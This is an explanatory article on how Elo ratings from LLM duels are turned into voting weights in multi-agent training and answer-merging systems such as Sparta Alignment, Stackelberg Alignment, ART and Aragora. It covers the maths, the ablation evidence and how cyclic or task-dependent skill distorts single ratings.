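# Elo ratings for AI agents: how duels set voting weight, and whether the scheme can be gamed

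## Elo ratings, duels and weighted votes

An Elo rating is a number that estimates a competitor's strength from its results against others. The physicist Arpad Elo developed the method for chess around 1959, and it has since spread to Go, football, Scrabble and video games. AI researchers use it too, mostly to rank large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind chatbots). A smaller group of systems also gives higher-rated models more influence over later decisions.

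In a duel, two agents (AI models in the group) answer the same prompt, and other agents, the judges, score both answers. The system combines the scores, then raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's. The two duellists may judge the next duel, where their new ratings set how much their scores count. *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this loop to train LLMs.

The rating therefore records how well an agent has answered and also sets the agent's voting weight, which is how much its score or answer counts when the group's judgments are combined. In chess, a high rating brings invitations and titles, but it doesn't let a player decide the results of other players' games.

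### The formula

Suppose agent A has rating $R_A$ and agent B has rating $R_B$. The expected score of A is the share of points that the ratings predict for A against B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so where draws cannot happen the expected score is simply A's predicted chance of winning. After the duel the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

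$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is A's actual score, and $K$, the K-factor, is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. If both agents have the same K-factor, B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total of their ratings doesn't change.

Suppose an agent rated 1600 duels one rated 1400, with $K = 32$. The exponent is $-200/400 = -0.5$, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so the favourite's expected score is $1/1.316$, or 0.76. The conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same figure for a 200-point gap. The favourite gains $32 \times (1 - 0.76) = 7.7$ points if it wins and drops $32 \times 0.76 = 24.3$ points if it loses. A win by the lower-rated agent therefore moves both ratings about three times as far as the expected result does. A draw lowers the favourite's rating by 8.3 points.

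Some AI systems replace the plain win or loss with a graded score, which can lower the winner's rating. Khan (2025) describes *ART*, a framework in which LLM agents compete in tournaments and then pool their answers, and works through an example with the same pairing of 1600 and 1400 and the same K-factor. The favourite's answer scores 85 and its opponent's 70. Khan divides the margin of 15 by 200 and adds 0.5 to get a duel score of 0.575. Because this is below the expected 0.76, the favourite's rating falls to 1594.1 even though its answer was better. It would have to win by about 52 points to gain anything. Under Elo's rule for plain wins, the winner's rating goes up, and a designer who feeds margins into the formula can lose that property without noticing.

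A large K-factor quickly brings a misplaced rating to about the right level, but then lets every lucky result move it too much. FIDE therefore lowers K in stages, from 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, to 20 for players below 2400, and 10 for those who have reached 2400, with a separate rule for juniors. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which uses an LLM judge to compare systems that write peer reviews, copies this approach with a K of 32 for the first 30 matches, 16 up to 500 matches and 10 after that. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) varied the constants of several ranking methods on human comparisons of LLM answers and found Elo markedly sensitive to its K-factor.

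### Why the rule corrects itself

If the ratings are accurate, an agent at 1600 can't raise its rating on average by duelling weaker agents. Suppose its true chance of winning is 76%. It gains 7.7 points in 76% of duels and loses 24.3 in the other 24%. Averaged over all duels, the gains and losses each come to about 5.8 points per duel, so they cancel.

The general version takes one line. Write $p$ for the true chance of a win and leave draws aside. The drift, or average change in the rating per duel, is

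$$p\,K(1 - E_A) + (1 - p)\,K(0 - E_A) = K\,(p - E_A)$$

An agent whose rating is too high for its real chances tends to lose points, and one whose rating is too low tends to gain them. If the agent at 1600 beats its opponent only 65% of the time, its drift is $32 \times (0.65 - 0.76)$, an average loss of about 3.5 points per duel, and its opponent gains as much. The drift shrinks as the rating gap narrows and reaches zero at about 108 points, where the formula gives 0.65. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, give this drift equation and point out that for two players exactly one rating gap has zero drift.

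A rating with zero drift still moves after every duel. In the example, the favourite's rating changes by 7.7 or 24.3 points even when it was exactly right beforehand. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that ratings settle into a stable spread around the players' true skills. For small K-factors, their bound on the average error shrinks with the square root of $K$, so cutting $K$ to a quarter halves the bound. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, show that a player's long-run average rating is generally slightly off its true value, although the predicted chance of winning the next match is right on average. Both proofs assume that each player has one fixed skill and that only differences in skill affect who wins.

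For agents, $p$ has a further limitation, because a win in these duels means that the judges scored one answer higher. The rule therefore corrects towards the rate at which this set of judges prefers the agent's answers. That equals the rate at which the agent's answers are better only if the judges can tell which answer is better.

### Only differences count

Adding 1000 points to both ratings in the example doesn't change the expected score, because the formula uses only the difference between them. An agent rated 2600 still has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 2400. The scale can therefore start anywhere, and FIDE describes its own rating scale as "an arbitrary one".

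AI researchers have chosen different starting points for their Elo scales. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) sets an old version of GPT-4 at 1000. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) builds its scale around 1500 and notes that "only differences are meaningful". *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates 39 LLMs at board games, sets the weakest model in each game at zero. On its chess scale, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 1648 and GPT-6 Astra 1437. The 211-point gap implies that Gemini should take about 77% of the points when the two meet. The 1648 has no meaning on its own, so it shouldn't be compared with a human club player's rating.

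This matters when a system multiplies votes by the ratings themselves, because the ratio between two ratings depends on where zero is set. It doesn't make predictions worse, because they use only the difference between ratings, which stays the same wherever zero is.

### The statistical model underneath

Elo's formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

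$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Setting $\pi = 10^{R/400}$ gives Elo's expected score. A rating of 1600 corresponds to a strength of 10,000 and a rating of 1400 to about 3,162, so the higher-rated agent's expected score is 10,000 divided by 13,162, which is 0.76 again. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated agent.

There are two ways to estimate these strengths. One is to find the set of strengths that makes all the results together most probable. The other is Elo's rule, which takes the results one at a time and slightly adjusts the two agents' ratings after each. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti explain that Elo's rule is a case of stochastic gradient descent, a general method of fitting a model by many small steps, each based on a little of the data. Under Elo's rule, the order of the duels can affect the final ratings, so *SciArena* (2025), a platform that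 ranks LLMs on questions about scientific literature, fits the Bradley–Terry model to all its comparisons at once.

It is less clear whether the batch method is better overall. Daynauth and colleagues tested both methods on nearly 245,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. In trios where one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, the Bradley–Terry fit kept that order 77% of the time and Elo 68%. But Elo was better at predicting comparisons not used to compute the ratings, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.90 against 0.82. On a smaller data set with evenly spread matches, the two methods tied at 0.87. Whichever method is more accurate, a group of agents that needs new voting weights before the next judgment has a practical reason to prefer updates after every duel.

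### From equal votes to weighted votes

The ordinary way for a group to decide is one agent, one vote. Each judge picks the answer it scores higher, every pick counts as 1, and the answer with more picks wins. In a weighted vote each pick counts as much as the judge's voting weight, and the answer with the larger total wins. Where judges give scores, the system can take a weighted mean instead. If judge $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives an answer the score $s_k$, the combined score is

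$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With equal weights this is the ordinary average.

Suppose three judges score two answers out of ten. The first gives answer A 8 and answer B 6, and the other two each give A 5 and B 7. With equal weights, B wins the vote by 2 to 1 and has the higher average, 6.7 to 6.0. If the first judge has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, A wins with the same scores, by 3 to 2 in the vote and by 6.8 to 6.4 in the weighted mean.

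The two methods differ when one judge has more than half of the total weight. That judge decides every weighted vote between two answers, but under a weighted mean the others can still prevail if they score the two answers far enough apart. If the first judge had preferred A by only 8 to 7, and the others had preferred B by 8 to 3, B would have had the higher weighted mean, 7.4 to 6.0.

The argument for unequal weights is that some judges are better than others, and an equal vote ignores that difference. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), a successor to Sparta Alignment, takes a weighted mean of scores from 1 to 10 so that models with stronger track records contribute more. One problem is that models earn these track records by answering prompts, but the weights apply to how they judge answers.

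Evidence that rating-based weights help is limited. In Khan's framework, agents support one another's answers with weights derived from their Elo ratings. Weighted voting reached an average quality of 82.8, against 81.2 for taking the top response. But Khan tested only three mock agents, whose quality he had set in advance at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Their ratings started at 1500 and reached 1612, 1502 and 1386 after ten tournaments. This correct ranking confirms that Elo's rule can sort agents built to differ in quality, but it provides little evidence about real LLMs. Khan also didn't report results for a plain majority vote, which would be the most useful comparison.

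### Three uses of Elo in AI

The word "Elo" turns up in many AI papers, and most of them have nothing to do with voting weight.

The most familiar use is the leaderboard, a public ranking based on people or LLM judges comparing the answers of two models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* estimates its ratings from about 1.8 million such comparisons. Leaderboard ratings are often Bradley–Terry estimates on an Elo-like scale, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes for Chatbot Arena. A model at the top gains prestige and perhaps customers, but its rating gives it no vote on the next comparison. Some leaderboards do weight votes. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks agents that operate computers, gives each judge a trust weight between 0.1 and 1, so even a distrusted judge has some influence. These weights belong to the judges, not to the agents being rated.

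Elo can also rank items other than agents, such as candidate answers. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) has several LLMs compare items in pairs and gives the items Elo scores. It tests two ways of combining the LLMs' judgments. The first requires a set level of agreement, say 75%, before an item counts as the winner, and otherwise leaves both scores unchanged. The second updates the scores separately for each LLM, so if 80% prefer one item, the net push in its favour is 60%. Both methods give every LLM equal weight, regardless of its past performance.

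Only the third use, giving agents voting weight, is at issue here. When a rating sets voting weight, an error in it affects the next judgment, which decides who wins the next duel and so helps set the next ratings. In the other two uses, a wrong rating misleads a leaderboard's readers or may lead someone to pick a poor answer.

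## How agents' duels become voting weight

Sparta Alignment trains a group of LLMs together to avoid two weaknesses that Jiang and colleagues see in several earlier methods, where one model writes answers, scores them itself and learns from the scores. An LLM tends to favour its own answers, so training on its own scores strengthens whatever bias it started with. Its answers also resemble one another, so it learns little from comparing them. A group helps with both problems, because other models judge each answer and the answers come from different models. But judges disagree, so the group needs a rule for combining their scores, and Sparta Alignment bases that rule on ratings.

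### A duel in Sparta Alignment

The group consists of ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open LLM with about seven billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues trained each version on a different part of Tulu-v2, a public collection of instructions and answers, so that each had its own specialism, for example code or scientific literature. All ten start with the same rating, which Jiang and colleagues call reputation.

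Training runs for eight rounds of 1,000 prompts each. For each prompt, the system picks one model at random. It then draws an opponent, with probability 0.6 from all the other models and otherwise from the five whose ratings are closest to the first model's. Each of those five therefore has a 14.7% chance of selection, and each of the other four has 6.7%, so nearly three-quarters of duels are between models with similar ratings. Jiang and colleagues expect these duels to produce more informative comparisons, and they keep the random draws so that each model still meets a variety of opponents.

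The two duellists answer the prompt, and the other eight models score both answers out of ten without an answer key. The system then averages the eight scores for each answer, using each judge's rating directly as its weight. The answer with the higher weighted average wins.

### How a result changes the ratings

Sparta Alignment doesn't use the chess formula. After a duel between models $i$ and $j$, whose answers received mean scores $\bar{s}_i$ and $\bar{s}_j$, the rating of $i$ changes as follows:

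$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + \kappa\,(\bar{s}_i - \bar{s}_j)\,\tanh(\sigma_i)\,\max\big(|\Phi(z_i) - \Phi(z_j)|,\ \epsilon\big)$$

The constant $\kappa$ acts as a K-factor, and Jiang and colleagues set it to 1. The next term is the score gap, so a clear win moves the ratings further than a narrow one. In Khan's framework a favourite can win a duel and lose points, but that can't happen here because the gap is positive for the winner and negative for the loser.

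The term $\tanh(\sigma_i)$ controls how quickly a model's rating changes. $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the rating's recent changes, with a lower limit above zero. The tanh function maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1, so 0.5 becomes 0.46 and 3 becomes 0.995. A rating that has recently varied a lot therefore changes at almost the full rate, while a steady one changes more slowly. FIDE's falling K-factor has the same purpose, but it depends on how many games the player has completed rather than on how settled the rating looks.

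The last term compares the two models' strength. Here $z_i = (R_i - R_j)/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$ is the rating gap relative to how unsteady the two ratings are, and the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts it into a predicted chance of winning. Jiang and colleagues include this term to give larger gains for defeating stronger opponents, although as printed it has the same size whichever model wins. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps ratings changing when the two models are nearly level. All ratings are equal in the first duel, so $\epsilon$ alone sets the size of this term.

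Suppose a model rated 110 beats one rated 100 by a mean score of 7.2 to 6.4, and both have a $\sigma$ of 5. The score gap is 0.8, and $\tanh(5)$ is almost 1. The predicted chances of winning are 0.92 and 0.08, which differ by 0.84. The winner gains $0.8 \times 1 \times 0.84 = 0.67$ points and the loser drops by the same amount. If the winner's $\sigma$ were 0.5 instead, the winner would gain 0.35 points and the loser would drop 0.76. This formula can therefore change the total of the ratings, unlike Elo's rule with a shared K-factor.

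So a single duel changes a judge's weight very little. But each model fights about 200 duels a round, or 1,600 over all of training, and these small changes can add up.

### A vote that the weights reverse

Take three judges with ratings of 120, 100 and 80. They give answer A scores of 9, 6 and 4, and answer B scores of 6, 7 and 7. Two of the three prefer B, and B also has the higher plain average, 6.67 to 6.33. Weighting by rating gives

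$$\bar{s}_A = \frac{120 \times 9 + 100 \times 6 + 80 \times 4}{300} = 6.67, \qquad \bar{s}_B = \frac{120 \times 6 + 100 \times 7 + 80 \times 7}{300} = 6.60$$

so A wins. The judge rated 120 preferred A by three points and the judge rated 80 preferred B by three points. With equal weights these two cancel, and the middle judge's one-point preference settles the matter. With weights of 120 and 80 they no longer cancel, and what is left over outweighs the middle judge.

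The reversal depends on where the rating scale starts. Adding 1,000 to all three ratings leaves the gaps between the judges unchanged, but B now wins by 6.66 to 6.36 because the weights of 1,120, 1,100 and 1,080 are almost equal. Sparta Alignment does not report the starting rating, so readers cannot tell from the formula how unequal the votes became.

When weights do decide a duel, the margin is often small, as in this example. A gap of 0.07 moves the ratings by at most 0.07 points, so the duellists' voting weights hardly change. In the training data, however, the system records only that A beat B, so a narrow win counts the same as a win by five points.

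### From verdicts to training

At the end of each round, the system has about 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a winner and a loser. All ten models then train on all the pairs, including those from duels they had no part in. They train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises a model's probability of producing the winning answer relative to the losing one. The trained models keep their ratings and start the next round.

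Because the whole group trains on the verdicts, a high-rated judge that tips one changes what every model learns, including the models that will judge later duels. In an ordinary weighted vote, a wrong verdict would affect only one decision.

Jiang and colleagues tested Sparta Alignment on 12 datasets covering medicine, cultural norms, mathematics, commonsense reasoning, instruction following and truthfulness. They compared it with the best of the ten starting models and with four methods that train a single model on its own answers. Two of those methods also had outside help, with SPIN using reference answers and SPPO using a separate scoring model. Sparta Alignment had the best score on 10 of the 12 datasets, including one tie.

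Sparta Alignment trailed the best competitor on only two tests, both small. On a set of questions about national customs, it scored 0.688 against 0.699, a gap of one or two questions out of 132. On Knowledge Crosswords, which tests reasoning over linked facts, it scored 0.560 against 0.580, a gap of four questions out of 200. Many of its wins were also narrow, and Jiang and colleagues mark only five of the 12 results as significantly better than the best competitor's.

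Sparta Alignment reports an average gain of 7%, but the gain varies widely by dataset. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, it scored 7.12 against 5.56 for the strongest competitor, a gain of 28%. On COM², which tests commonsense reasoning in free text, it scored 6.35 against 5.74. On six of the ten datasets where it came first or tied, the gain was under 3%.

Another LLM, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored the answers for both Alpaca and COM². The judges inside Sparta Alignment seem to have favored long answers. In the case studies that Jiang and colleagues examined, the judges consistently rejected the shorter of two answers even when both reached the same conclusion. A group trained on such verdicts will probably write longer answers, and an outside LLM with the same bias would give those answers higher scores. This bias can't explain all of the improvement, since accuracy also rose on questions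 with fixed answers, from 0.623 to 0.662 on MedQA (medical exam questions) and from 0.785 to 0.813 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

For each dataset, Jiang and colleagues selected the model that achieved the reported score by its results on separate validation questions with known answers, not by its rating. They chose from 80 saved versions, produced by ten models over eight rounds. The best version sometimes descended from a model that had not been the best at the start, as on GSM8K. Luck can also affect the result more with 80 versions to choose from than with a single-model method, which produces only the successive versions of one model.

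Ten different models did 18.5% better than ten copies of one model, averaged over three datasets. A group of ten also beat a group of three by 19.1% on Alpaca and 33.1% on COM². In a group of three, each duel leaves only one judge, whose weight cancels out of the weighted mean. The larger group therefore had more writers, more judges and vote weights that affected the result, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

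### What the ablation shows about the votes

Jiang and colleagues ran ablations on Sparta Alignment, removing four parts in turn and measuring how much worse the rest performed. One of the four parts is an optional rule that permanently cuts the weight of some low-ranked judges.

| Version | Alpaca | COM² | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.12 | 6.35 | 0.662 | 0.813 |
| No rating updates | 6.17 | 5.49 | 0.647 | 0.765 |
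| No extra cut for low-ranked judges | 6.63 | 6.10 | 0.651 | 0.781 |
| No random choice of opponent | 6.04 | 5.73 | 0.654 | 0.779 |
| No preference for near-equal opponents | 6.74 | 5.96 | 0.659 | 0.804 |

Without rating updates, scores on Alpaca and COM² fall by about 13%. The model gets about 32 fewer questions right out of 659 on GSM8K, and about 10 fewer out of 637 on MedQA. The MedQA loss could easily be chance, and Jiang and colleagues report only one figure per version, with no spread over repeated runs. But the rating system as a whole seems to help this training loop, since all four scores fall without the updates and the losses on the open-ended tasks are large.

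It is much harder to say whether the weighted votes are responsible. Freezing the ratings keeps all judges' weights equal, but it also stops the system from finding near-equal opponents, since every model has the same rating, and from picking out low-ranked judges. The table also shows the effect of losing each of these two functions separately. On Alpaca, losing them lowered the score by 0.38 and 0.49 points respectively, a total of 0.87, while freezing the ratings lowered it by 0.95. The two losses add up to 0.014 of the 0.015 drop on MedQA and 0.041 of the 0.048 drop on GSM8K. The largest unexplained part is on COM², at 0.22 of 0.86 points. Such effects needn't add up, so this comparison is rough at best, but it suggests that multiplying scores by ratings contributed little beyond matchmaking and the extra cut for low-ranked judges, which is itself a way of turning ratings into weights.

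The ablation measures how well a model performs after up to eight rounds of learning, not how often the group picked the better answer, and one can improve without the other. Choosing opponents without any randomness hurt performance on Alpaca more than freezing the ratings did, although it changed which answers the models compared and left the rule for weighting votes untouched. Ratings could likewise help by arranging useful comparisons, even if the weighted vote were no more accurate than an equal one. More accurate verdicts might also make little difference to a model that has already learned most of what it can from the pairs.

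A more direct test would need no training. GSM8K problems have known answers, so one could take every duel in which one model was right and the other wrong, total the judges' scores with and without the weights, and see which total picks the right answer more often. Jiang and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their closest result is a weak positive correlation, averaging 0.21, between a model's rating and its own test performance, which measures how well it answers rather than how well it judges.

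### Stackelberg Alignment

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, by Christina Hahn, Shangbin Feng and colleagues, appeared in September 2026. It presents Stackelberg Alignment, a successor to Sparta Alignment, which Feng and one other author also worked on. The paper focuses mainly on which prompts to use. If every model answers a prompt equally well, or every model fails it, the models learn nothing from a duel on it, and the useful prompts change as the models improve.

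The name comes from game theory, where a Stackelberg game has a leader who moves first and followers who respond. Here the leader is an algorithm called EXP3, and the followers are the LLMs. EXP3 repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs are unknown and may change. It starts by choosing evenly among 64 prompts and then favours those that have produced useful duels. Training has eight rounds of 64 duels, or 512 in all, compared with 8,000 in Sparta Alignment.

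The judging is almost unchanged, and the rating formula has the same three factors. But EXP3 now also uses the weighted scores to learn which prompts to choose. A prompt earns a higher reward if the answers score above 3 out of 10 but leave plenty of room for improvement, and if the gap between the two answers is near a target. The target gap starts at 60% of the scale and falls to 15%. High-rated judges therefore have more influence over both who wins and which prompts come up again.

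Hahn and colleagues replaced the fixed constant $\kappa$ with a decaying K-factor. For a model that has had $n$ rating updates it is

$$K = \max\big(5,\ 10 \times 0.9^{\lfloor n/10 \rfloor}\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. K starts at 10, falls by a tenth after every ten updates and reaches its minimum of 5 after 70. The rating formula divides K by 20, so the constant that corresponds to $\kappa$ goes from 0.5 down to 0.25.

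They also set a floor above zero for the ratings. Sparta's formula has no floor, so a judge's rating could turn negative. With ratings as weights, each point that judge gave an answer would then lower the answer's total. The floor prevents this and ensures that even a judge that keeps losing duels keeps some voting weight.

Matchmaking now follows a schedule. Early in training, the system favours opponents with very different ratings, because the stronger model will usually win and the training pairs will be clear. Later it favours opponents with similar ratings, because their duels show finer distinctions. For example, if a model rated 110 could face opponents rated 105, 100 or 90, the schedule would strongly favour the one rated 90 at the start and the one rated 105 by the end. One duel in five uses a random opponent instead.

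As before, the models can train on the winning and losing answers by DPO, though Hahn and colleagues leave out ties. They also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which each model writes four answers to a prompt, the judges score all four, and the model learns to favour the answers that scored best. The judges' scores serve as the rewards, and those of higher-rated judges count for more.

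### What the successor's results can tell us

Hahn and colleagues ran both versions on three groups of models and compared them with Sparta Alignment and seven other methods. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Group | Sparta Alignment | Stackelberg, DPO | Stackelberg, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine specialised models | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Eight models from academic projects | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.544 |
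| Four general-purpose models | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.609 |

The GRPO version came first in all three groups, ahead of Sparta Alignment by 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2%. These gains are almost irrelevant to whether rating-based votes work, because the version of Sparta Alignment in this comparison used the same rating system and the same schedule for choosing opponents. The DPO version differs from Sparta Alignment in how it selects prompts, and the GRPO version also changes the training method. The DPO version scored 4.6% higher than Sparta Alignment in the first group, 1.3% higher in the second and slightly lower in the third.

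Hahn and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusion that ablations show a benefit from both rating-weighted judging and rating-based matchmaking. The ablations they report don't support this claim. They vary the choice of opponents, the number of models and the kind of leader, but none gives the judges equal weights.

The test of matchmaking is also weak. Hahn and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents, using the group of eight models and a set of mathematics problems. Their own schedule, which moves from unequal to near-equal opponents, scored 0.865. The opposite schedule scored 0.878, always choosing near-equals scored 0.875, and always choosing the most unequal opponent scored 0.861. The best single model scored 0.857. Their own schedule ran for eight rounds and the other three for only two, so, as Hahn and colleagues acknowledge, the final scores aren't directly comparable.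 All four methods also use ratings to pick opponents, and the test didn't include random selection, which would show whether the ratings help.

The number of models had a different effect than it did in Sparta Alignment. On the same mathematics problems, groups of four, six and eight models scored 0.875, 0.880 and 0.865. The differences are small, and adding judges did not steadily improve the result.

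Hahn and colleagues report that on two tasks, ratings in the group of eight models spread out from their common starting point and settled by the fourth or fifth round, with a different model leading on each task. They take this as evidence of real differences in skill. The different leaders suggest that a model's rating on one kind of question is a poor guide to its rating on another. The settling is harder to interpret, because ratings that move in smaller steps look more settled whether or not the models' skill has stopped changing. With 64 duels a round, each model fights about 16 times, so if every duel brings one update, K, which limits the step size, reaches its minimum in the fifth round.

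### ART: ratings that help merge answers

ART, Khan's framework from December 2025, uses its ratings to help shape the pooled reply that a user sees, without training any models.

Every agent first answers the question and then criticises the others' answers. The system scores each answer on accuracy (35%), coherence (25%), completeness (25%) and relevance (15%). It then compares the answers in pairs, treats small differences as draws and updates the Elo ratings. If there are more than two agents, it divides the K-factor by the number of opponents, since each agent has several results at once. The agents can then revise their answers in response to the criticism and compete again, for three rounds by default.

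Khan describes several ways of producing the final reply. In weighted voting, the system picks the answer $r_i$ with the largest total

$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_j \cdot \text{support}(r_j, r_i), \qquad w_j = \frac{\text{normalize}(R_j)}{\sum_k \text{normalize}(R_k)}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of agent $j$ and the support measures how far its answer backs the other one. Khan doesn't define "normalize", and a great deal depends on it. Take the final ratings from his test, 1612, 1502 and 1386. If the function leaves them as they are, the weights are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, which is close to one agent, one vote. If it first subtracts the lowest rating, a common way of rescaling numbers, the weights become 0.66, 0.34 and 0. The top agent then holds two-thirds of the total weight and the bottom agent has none, though the ratings are the same.

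The sum also leaves out the weight of the agent that wrote the answer, so a high rating helps an agent promote other agents' answers but not its own. If all the answers support one another equally, the highest-rated agent's answer gets the smallest total, because its total excludes the largest weight, and the lowest-rated agent's answer wins.

The 8.4% improvement in overall quality that Khan reports is the rise in average score from 74.1 in the first round to 80.3 in the third, after the agents had revised their answers. It therefore measures the effect of revision, not of vote weighting. Khan presents it as a gain over single models, but the baseline was not a model working alone. Khan also used mock agents, so the result is little evidence of how even revision affects real LLMs.

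Khan separately compared four ways to produce the final reply. Two were weighted voting and taking the top response. The third merges parts of the best answers using the agents' weights, and it scored 80.5, below taking the top response. The fourth gives the best answers to an LLM and asks it to write a new one. Its formula contains no weights, and it scored highest at 83.4, slightly ahead of weighted voting. With these mock agents, then, weighting by rating was not needed for the best result and did not guarantee a good one.

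### Aragora and outside evidence

Aragora, which is software meant for general use, also offers rating-weighted votes. It runs debates among LLMs and can settle them by a simple majority, a two-thirds majority, unanimity or a weighted vote. The weights depend on each agent's Elo rating and its calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

According to Aragora's *ELO Rating and Calibration System*, ratings start at 1500 with a K-factor of 32, and an agent's result in a pair is its share of the two agents' combined score. If one agent scores 0.8 and the other 0.6, the first is credited with 57% of a win. This leads to the same problem as in Khan's example. An agent rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, so it would lose about 6 rating points despite winning 0.8 to 0.6. To break even, it would have to outscore its opponent by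 more than three to one.

Aragora differs from the training systems in two ways. It keeps separate ratings for subjects such as law and security, so a good record in one need not count in full in another. It can also adjust ratings on evidence from outside the debates. An agent gains points when a formal check confirms its claims and loses points when the check disproves them, and its rating can change after tests of how well it withstands attacks. This is only a description of the design, and it gives no evidence that the resulting votes pick better answers.

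Sparta Alignment and Stackelberg Alignment have no such correction. Both use validation questions with known answers to choose which trained model to keep, but the results never affect the ratings. If the judges wrongly reward a model throughout training, the validation results may keep it from being selected, but they won't reduce its voting weight during training.

| System | Who duels | Who judges | How a rating becomes a weight | Check from outside the group |
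|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta Alignment | Two of ten models with a common base | The other eight | The rating multiplies the judge's score; an extra rule cuts the weight of some low-ranked judges | None on the ratings; validation questions select the final model |
| Stackelberg Alignment | Two models from a group of four to nine | All the others | The rating multiplies the judge's score, with a floor under the rating | None on the ratings; validation questions select the final model |
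| ART | All agents, compared in pairs | The agents assess one another's answers | A normalised rating multiplies the agent's support for another answer | None |

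## What chess ratings assume, and whether agent duels meet it

Sparta Alignment, Stackelberg Alignment and ART each give an agent one rating and use it for every kind of prompt. Chess federations also give each player a single rating, but chess comes much closer to meeting the conditions under which that works. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, and the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Skill must change slowly relative to how often players compete, and neither the order of the games nor the choice of opponents should affect where the ratings settle. The rules of the game must also determine who won, regardless of what other players think.

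The point totals in the examples below come from the chess formula. They don't apply exactly to Sparta Alignment and Stackelberg Alignment, which use a different update formula. But that formula also predicts results from the gap between two ratings, so it depends on most of the same conditions.

### One rating for many kinds of task

A chess rating measures skill at one game. Agents in a duel may have to answer a medical question, write code or follow an everyday instruction, and an agent that is good at one of these may be poor at another. In Stackelberg Alignment, the leading model changed with the task. That is unsurprising, because one of its groups of models included both a model fine-tuned on biomedical texts and one built for planning, according to *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*.

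*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) shows how far rankings on single tasks can differ from an overall ranking. It takes published scores for eight players, mostly game-playing programs, on 57 Atari video games and finds the overall ranking that agrees best with the 57 separate ones. On 15 of the games, at least eight of the 28 possible pairs of players were in the opposite order to the overall ranking. These programs weren't LLMs, but summarising an LLM agent's performance on many tasks in one number raises the same problem.

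If skill depends on the task, a rating gap depends on the mix of prompts. If agent A beats agent B on 80% of coding prompts and 30% of medical ones, A wins 55% of duels when there are equal numbers of each, which corresponds to a gap of 35 points. When four prompts in five are about coding, A wins 70% and the gap grows to 147 points, although neither agent has changed. Stackelberg Alignment's leader algorithm alters the mix on purpose, so some of the changes in its ratings could come from the prompts.

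Differences between tasks can also make it impossible to place agents on a single scale of strength. Suppose three agents rank in the order A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on medicine and C, A, B on law. A third of the prompts come from each subject, and the better agent always wins. A then beats B in two-thirds of their duels (coding and law), B beats C in two-thirds (coding and medicine), and C beats A in two-thirds (medicine and law). No single ranking can describe this cycle, even though the agents have a clear order within each subject.

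### How a cycle lets the order of duels decide

In a more extreme cycle, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. All three start at 1500 with a K-factor of 32, and each pair meets ten times in a row. The table gives their final Elo ratings for three different orders of the pairs.

| Order of the matches | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, then B–C, then C–A | 1426 | 1532 | 1542 |
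| B–C, then C–A, then A–B | 1542 | 1426 | 1532 |
| C–A, then A–B, then B–C | 1532 | 1542 | 1426 |

Every agent finishes with ten wins and ten losses in all three cases, but the highest-rated agent is different each time and is always the winner of the last match. In the first row, A has already taken points from B when it meets C, so C's early wins count as upsets and earn it more than 16 points each. The final ratings also give B a 65% chance against A, even though B lost all ten of their duels.

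Mixing the duels greatly reduces this effect. If each pair meets only once, all three agents finish within three points of one another, although the last winner is still ahead. Sparta Alignment picks the first duellist at random, and Stackelberg Alignment takes the models in turn, so either would produce a run of ten identical duels only by chance. The order could still decide which of several closely rated agents leads at a given moment.

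A batch Bradley–Terry fit removes the effect of order completely. It gives A, B and C the same rating, since their records are equal. But it predicts an even chance in every duel, although every result is certain. No other set of single ratings can predict all three results correctly, because any ratings that favour A over B and B over C must also favour A over C, and C always beats A.

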